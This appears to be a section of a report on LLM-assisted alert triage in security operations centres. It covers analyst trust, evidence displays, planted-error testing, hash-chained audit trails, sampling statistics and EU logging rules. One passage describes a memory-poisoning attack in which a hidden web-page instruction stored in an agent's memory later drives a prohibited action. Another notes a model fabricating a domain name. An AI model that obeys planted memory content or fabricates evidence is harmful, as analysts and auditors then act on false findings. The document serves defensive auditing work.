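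The analysts hardly used the Companion until its evidence became easy to check. At first it reported its lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts did not want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They completed only three tickets with it in more than four weeks. The researchers then had software capture a screenshot of the page behind each lookup and attach it to the draft. After that, analysts used the Companion for 105 more tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of them.

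The model could produce only text, so an analyst who saw a screenshot knew that the model hadn't invented it. The analyst therefore didn't need to repeat the lookup, but still had to judge whether the model had looked up the right thing. The rise in use didn't come from a controlled test, because the researchers and analysts also changed the Companion's instructions during the trial, and the analysts worked different shifts.

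Analysts adopted the Companion's evidence more often than its conclusions. They reused at least part of its text on 98 tickets (91%), but agreed with the verdict on 72 (67%) and kept the recommended action on 74 (69%). The breakdown below follows from the published counts.

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
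| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

These analysts changed 36 of the Companion's verdicts, making 34 of them less serious, and accepted all 38 benign verdicts. If the Companion wrongly cleared any of those 38 alerts, the analysts' review did not catch it.

Local knowledge justified many of the changes. Of the 26 uncertain verdicts that analysts changed to benign, 15 concerned the same pattern, which appears when somebody uses a Cloudflare service to make a private machine reachable from the internet. Students at this university often do this, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided that information. The analysts' explanation was probably right in most cases, though an intruder using the service would leave the same pattern.

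Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts will trust AI too much. They describe an analyst who asked where a suspicious domain name had come from and discovered that the model had invented it. In another case, the Companion treated an example of malware in an alert's reference section as if it had been on the affected machine, but the analyst closed the ticket as benign. These cases show that analysts sometimes catch errors, but not how often, because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets to find errors the analysts had missed.

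The SOC's managers also gave only experienced analysts access to the Companion to reduce this risk, so the results may not apply to beginners. Even these analysts sent it a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets. Towards the end, one of them told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

Human editing can improve what a model writes. In Kramer and colleagues' study, summaries that analysts and a model produced together looked more promising than those the model wrote alone. The benefit depends on editors looking for errors instead of only polishing the text.

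### Changing what analysts see

A SOC could show analysts the evidence before the verdict and its rationale. The results of the paragraph group in Irons's experiment suggest what this might achieve. If 60 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong and analysts behaved like the participants, analysts given only explanations would miss about 36 errors and reject 18 correct verdicts. Those given only evidence would miss about 12 errors and reject 149 correct verdicts. Evidence is then the better choice if a missed error is more than about 5.5 times as harmful as a needless review. A missed attack is usually far more harmful than that, so most SOCs should accept the additional reviews.

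The choice of evidence matters as much as the order. Warren and colleagues warn that a system could persuade people with cherry-picked evidence. They also describe a proposal, which they did not test, for software to present evidence for and against each possible conclusion without recommending one. For FIN-BK-02, such software would show the 02:09 remote login next to the task and the ticket, if it had found the login.

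Rastogi and colleagues propose adjusting the amount of detail to the analyst's role. First-line analysts would see a short summary and the next steps, incident responders would see timelines, and the most senior analysts could inspect the model itself. The researchers also sketch a curve on which trust rises with detail up to a point and then falls. They based the curve on rough averages of interview remarks. The amount of detail that produces the most trust also may not expose the most errors.

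In a reported test in a simulated SOC, this design cut the average time per alert from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes. Analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time, up from 64% with basic explanations. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and matching the model's confidence is desirable only if that confidence is well calibrated.

Giving first-line analysts less detail is risky because they decide which alerts to dismiss, and the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* thought that people with less expertise were more likely to trust a model uncritically. Hiding the records from them would make checking hardest for the analysts who most need to do it. A short summary that links each statement to its record would save reading time without making the verdict harder to check.

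A SOC could test whether any of these displays works by planting errors. It would add old alerts with known answers to the queue, attach wrong verdicts and rationales to them, and count how many the analysts catch. Irons and colleagues used planted errors to measure reliance, but did not test whether planting errors makes people more careful.

The checking-cost model suggests that planted errors could make checking worthwhile for analysts. If analysts believe that 2% of the model's verdicts are wrong and know that 3% of the queue consists of planted errors, they face about a 4.9% chance of error on each alert. That is enough to justify a four-minute check, provided that missing a planted error has some consequence for the analyst. But if the model's real error rate is 2% and a missed error loses the SOC 100 minutes, each four-minute check on a real alert would save only about two minutes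 on average.

Measurement is therefore a better reason to plant errors. If analysts catch 20 of 50 planted errors with one display and 40 of 50 with another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* calls for a similar experiment, in which junior and senior analysts would triage alerts under time pressure while researchers vary the reasoning, citations and confidence scores.

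Asking analysts to decide before they see the verdict keeps the rationale from influencing their first judgement and produces an independent opinion to compare with the model's. Warren and colleagues describe this method, known as cognitive forcing, but did not test it. When the analyst and the model disagree, the SOC should re-examine the evidence instead of automatically siding with the analyst, since people also often misjudge alerts and explain them wrongly.

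The drawback of independent decisions is the time they take. At Khanna's estimate of an hour per detection, 200 alerts would take 200 hours, compared with about 13 hours for four-minute checks. A SOC could limit independent decisions to a random 5% of the alerts, which would take about 10 hours.

The sample should include alerts that software closed automatically, because a better display can't help if no analyst opens the case. If FIN-BK-02 were in the sample, a reviewer who read the rationale first would probably look for a backup task and find one, while one who started with the alert and the logs would have to work out what the server had downloaded.

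## What an auditor can reconstruct

Suppose a company finds an intruder in its finance systems seven months after software closed the FIN-BK-02 alert. An auditor reviewing the case may want to know what the triage system did that night, whether its data justified closing the alert, and why the model decided to close it. Answering each question requires different stored items.

| Stored item | What did the system do? | Did its data justify the verdict? | Why did the model decide so? |
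|---|---|---|---|
| Alert as the model received it | Where the investigation started | Part of the evidence | Input for reruns |
| Queries, with time, period and outcome | Where it looked | Value of an empty result | Input for reruns |
| Raw results | What it found | Most of the evidence | Input for reruns |
| Prompt, model version and settings | Which system ran, under which instructions | Standard of evidence it had to apply | Needed for reruns |
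| Rationale | What it wrote | Statements to check | Reasons to test |
| Reviewer's action | Who accepted or changed the verdict | No help | No help |

An auditor who has only the rationale can't establish what the system did, whether the data justified the verdict, or what decided it. Suppose the rationale describes a nightly backup with a scheduled task, a change ticket and no other traffic to the outside address. A model can write that there was no other traffic without running a search, and the task may have started at another time. The rationale may also omit the account's name, which decided the verdict in most runs of the invented test. The text is good evidence only of what the model wrote and what a reviewer could have read.

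With fuller records, an auditor can establish exactly what a system did. Tsegai and colleagues compared five agent designs and stored the queries, results and decisions from each investigation in order. When the server rejected a query, they kept its error message, so an auditor could tell a failed search from one that found nothing. A program then rebuilt the verdicts from all 6,235 stored investigations and reproduced every design's totals. A second program, which shared no code with the first, agreed in every case on whether the searches had found records.

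A wrong verdict may still have been justified by the data available. Three of the 225 attack alerts in that study came from log lines that were identical to lines from harmless activity except for the time and process number. An auditor who had only such a line couldn't fault the agent for closing the alert. Surrounding records might have distinguished the attack from the harmless activity, so the auditor also needs to know what the agent could have searched.

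The stored prompt should include everything that software added to it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden instruction and saves some of the page to its memory. A later session retrieves the saved text and takes a prohibited action. A triage agent could similarly reuse a note that downloads by svc-backup are routine, even if the note came from text an intruder wrote. To find the cause, an auditor would need the note and its origin as well as the FIN-BK-02 case file.

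### Evidence that outlives the logs

If the SIEM deletes logs after 90 days, an auditor working seven months later cannot look up the records identified as E1, E2 and E3 unless the evidence trail contains copies of them.

If the SOC saves only the records the model cited, an auditor will have only those records once the logs are deleted. The 02:09 remote login, the most important record, would be lost if the model retrieved it but didn't cite it. The SOC should therefore save every result the model received. An auditor would still need the original logs to look for records the system never retrieved, so for a finance server, a SOC could keep a few valuable sources for longer, such as remote logins and process starts.

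### Detecting changes to the trail

The SOC can keep the trail in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let ordinary users change or delete old ones. AIDA's ledger works this way during an investigation. But an administrator, or an intruder with administrator rights, may be able to bypass the restriction.

Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. Software computes a hash for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash:

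hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ contentsᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's position and ‖ means joining the pieces. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, builds its log this way using the standard hash function SHA-256.

In a toy version, each hash is the last three digits of 7 times the previous hash plus a number from the entry, starting from 100. In this variant of the FIN-BK-02 case, the system searched for remote logins and found one.

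| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert at 02:14 | 214 | 7 × 100 + 214 = 914 | 914 |
| Search finds 1 remote login | 1 | 7 × 914 + 1 = 6,399 | 399 |
| Alert closed with confidence 0.92 | 92 | 7 × 399 + 92 = 2,885 | 885 |

Suppose someone later changes the number of remote logins from 1 to 0. The calculation for that entry now gives 398, which doesn't match the stored 399. If the person also replaces 399 with 398, the last entry should have the hash 878, which doesn't match the stored 885. Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can replace 885 as well, and the chain will then pass every check. The change is detectable only if somebody kept a copy of 885 elsewhere. (The toy function is easy to cheat because many different entries give the same three digits. SHA-256 has far too many possible outputs for this to be practical.)

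The outside copy, or anchor, can be kept in storage that another organisation controls. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies hash chains to robots, notes that the time between anchors limits how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. With one anchor a day, an intruder could rewrite the log of an alert that software closed a few hours earlier. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if a company runs the log itself, outsiders still have to trust the company. This may be acceptable for an internal review, but a regulator or an insurer might want an anchor outside the company's control.

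A valid hash chain shows that nobody has changed the text since the last anchor, but not that an entry was true when the software wrote it. A fabricated record E4 or an incorrect rationale would get a valid hash like any other entry, so the auditor still has to check the text against the raw results.

### Why a rerun may give a different verdict

To find out why the model closed the alert, an auditor has to rerun the model on altered inputs, as in the faithfulness tests. But the model may give a different verdict even on the original input.

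One reason is that models usually choose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. Tsegai and colleagues used 0.2 for four of their five designs and 0.7 for the one that relied on differences between runs. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't always remove the variation, because a server may process several requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change the word chosen.

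The server may also save time by keeping intermediate calculations for text the model processed earlier in a session. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that these calculations can still affect decisions after other software restores the agent's files to an earlier state. It recommends logging an identifier for the server's session, or recording that the provider doesn't reveal one.

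Vendors update and withdraw models. Tsegai and colleagues identify their model by its dated release, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is more useful to an auditor than "GPT-4.1". But if the vendor has withdrawn that release, nobody can test it. A newer release may give the same verdict for different reasons, so testing it would provide weak evidence about the original.

A single rerun is therefore hard to interpret, whatever its verdict. If the auditor reruns the original model 20 times on the saved results and it closes the alert 19 times, closing it was the model's normal response to that evidence. If it closes the alert only twice, the original verdict was probably due to chance, and the SOC should worry about how many others were too. Even reruns on altered inputs can't establish with certainty what caused the original verdict seven months ago.

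### The cost of keeping everything

Hash chaining takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that chaining adds a median delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day and 20 events per alert would need about 100 MB of extra storage a day.

The text that the model reads and writes takes up more space, but not much. The full version of AIDA processed about 37,000 tokens per alert in the smaller experiment. At four bytes per token, 10,000 alerts a day would produce about 540 GB a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's text would cost about $11 a month, far less than running the agents.

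Keeping the original logs costs more. If each of 1,000 machines produces 1 GB a week, a year's logs take up 52 TB, which costs about $1,000 a month to store at the same price. Storage that analysts can search quickly usually costs much more.

Privacy is a reason to limit what a SOC keeps. Alert records can contain account names, working hours, websites and parts of messages, mostly from people who did nothing wrong. An audit trail that covers every closed alert for years is a detailed record of employees' behaviour. An intruder who obtained it could also learn which kinds of activity the model dismisses.

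As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* encrypts the sensitive contents of its log and computes the chain from their hashes. When the retention period ends, software erases the contents but keeps the hashes and decisions, so the chain remains valid. An auditor can then confirm that the system closed an alert, but can no longer judge whether the data justified closing it.

Hashes don't always protect the erased information. A whole log record is hard to guess from its hash, but an IPv4 address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a random secret to each record before hashing, and deleting the secret along with the contents, would prevent this.

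A SOC could keep the full trail for every alert for about a year, then erase the contents of most trails and keep only the verdicts and hashes. It could keep the full trail for longer for alerts on critical servers and a random sample of other closures. That first period should be longer than an intruder might plausibly stay hidden, since the trail is most valuable when somebody discovers an old attack.

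### What a clean sample proves

An auditor can estimate how often closures are wrong without waiting for an intrusion to be discovered. For example, auditors might re-examine a random sample of 300 from the 10,000 alerts a SOC has closed and find no missed attack.

If 100 of the 10,000 closures were attacks, each would have a 97% chance of staying out of the sample. The chance that all 100 did so would be about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. The clean sample is therefore good evidence against more than about 100 missed attack alerts, but it can't rule out 50 or 80. The 95% upper bound on the error rate p comes from a similar calculation:

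(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

For other samples with no missed attacks, dividing 3 by the number of alerts sampled gives nearly the same answer. To rule out 10 or more missed attacks among the 10,000 closures, auditors would have to re-examine about 2,600 of them, which would take about 2,600 hours at an hour each.

A clean sample also doesn't measure the share of attacks that a system catches. Suppose only 10 of the SOC's alerts came from attacks and the system closed 4 of them. A random sample of 300 closures would miss all four about 89% of the time. To measure that share, a SOC has to test the system on attacks, usually simulated ones.

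Auditors can find more mistakes per hour by reviewing riskier closures, such as those on finance servers or those whose searches found nothing. The error rate in such a sample doesn't apply to all closures, though, so a SOC should also review a random sample.

### Reading the rationale or starting from the raw data

The limit of about 100 missed attacks assumes that auditors recognise every missed attack in the sample. Participants in Irons's experiment caught 41% of errors when they read a model's explanation and 81% when they read relevant source paragraphs. If auditors caught missed attacks at those rates and found none in a sample of 300, the limit would be about 240 with explanations and 120 with source paragraphs. The participants weren't security staff, so these figures are only an illustration.

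An auditor who reads only the rationale is checking whether the model's account makes sense, and can find contradictions or a conclusion that doesn't follow. To investigate what happened, an auditor can start from the alert and the raw logs, without seeing the rationale or the verdict.

Some errors leave no trace in the rationale, so reading a larger sample won't expose them. Auditors could read 4,500 rationales, at four minutes each, in the 300 hours that 300 full investigations would take. If they had a 41% chance of catching any error, a clean result would rule out more than about 15 missed attacks, a much better limit than 120. But if the model never retrieved the remote login, the rationale wouldn't show the mistake, and the lower limit would be falsely reassuring.

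Like analysts, auditors should probably record their own verdict before they open the rationale. They need the original logs for this, not just the saved search results.

Even a full investigation can fail if the trusted evidence is false. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the breach of the phone-software company 3CX to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. In that attack, which became public in March 2023, intruders put malicious code into the company's own signed software. An auditor who compared a customer's file with the official release would have found a match, as in the variant of FIN-BK-02 where attackers tamper with the backup software. The 3CX case did not involve an audit of a language model's triage records. Tsegai and colleagues examined such records in their reconstruction, but the records came from a simulated company.

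### What the rules require in December 2026

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on logs apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. According to *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention rationales or prompts.

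Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, says otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the matching duty for companies that provide the systems. A SOC that kept logs for only six months would have no logs left for the auditor who opened FIN-BK-02 after seven months.

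A tool used only for cybersecurity is probably not high-risk. The Act classes some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but recital 55, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a system that looks for intrusions in an energy grid's networks and alerts security staff. The Commission does not class this system as high-risk, partly because it operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

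This conclusion has limits. A recital helps interpret a law but doesn't create a binding rule. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are also non-binding, and leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a system outside the infrastructure category can still be high-risk by another route, for instance as part of a regulated product. A triage system might fall under the Act's employment category if an employer also used it to evaluate staff behaviour.

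The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It left the log requirements in Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. It also provides that an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. A triage agent that could disconnect a power plant's control computers would therefore be harder to classify than one that only closes alerts. The high-risk rules will generally cover systems in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

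Other rules concern incidents, whether or not AI was involved. The table summarises them.

| Rules | What they require or recommend | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Reports on significant incidents, including the likely cause in the final report | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | Documentation of every personal-data breach, its effects and the response; notification unless a risk to people is unlikely | Notification within 72 hours of becoming aware |
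| US Securities and Exchange Commission rules from 2023 | Disclosure of a material incident's nature, scope, timing and impact by listed companies | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| NIST's incident-response guidance from April 2025 | Recording investigators' actions and preserving the integrity and origin of evidence; voluntary for private companies | None |

NIS2 applies to organisations of certain types and sizes, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Under its reporting article, which Hannes Snellman reproduces, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, notes that member states can set some of the details.

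The reporting periods in NIS2 and the GDPR start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If software closed the FIN-BK-02 case and nobody read it, the organisation could argue that it wasn't aware of an attack until seven months later. If an analyst had seen the 02:09 login and dismissed it, a regulator might ask why the organisation didn't recognise the attack then. The record of what the reviewer did can therefore matter more to the reporting deadlines than the model's rationale. NIS2 also requires the final report to give a likely cause, which may be impossible to establish if the original logs have expired.

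Some of these rules may soon change. EU member states have agreed a position on simplifying data-protection and cyber-reporting rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), published on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the proposal would amend the GDPR but still had to be negotiated between the EU institutions. The existing duties apply until the changes become law.

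None of these rules requires a SOC to keep a rationale for each alert it closes, to show that the rationale reflects what drove the verdict, or to be able to reproduce the verdict. NIST's guidance comes closest to describing a useful evidence trail, but private companies can ignore it. A SOC that wants to investigate a case like FIN-BK-02 seven months later has to keep the raw results, the prompt and the model version before it knows which closed alerts will matter.
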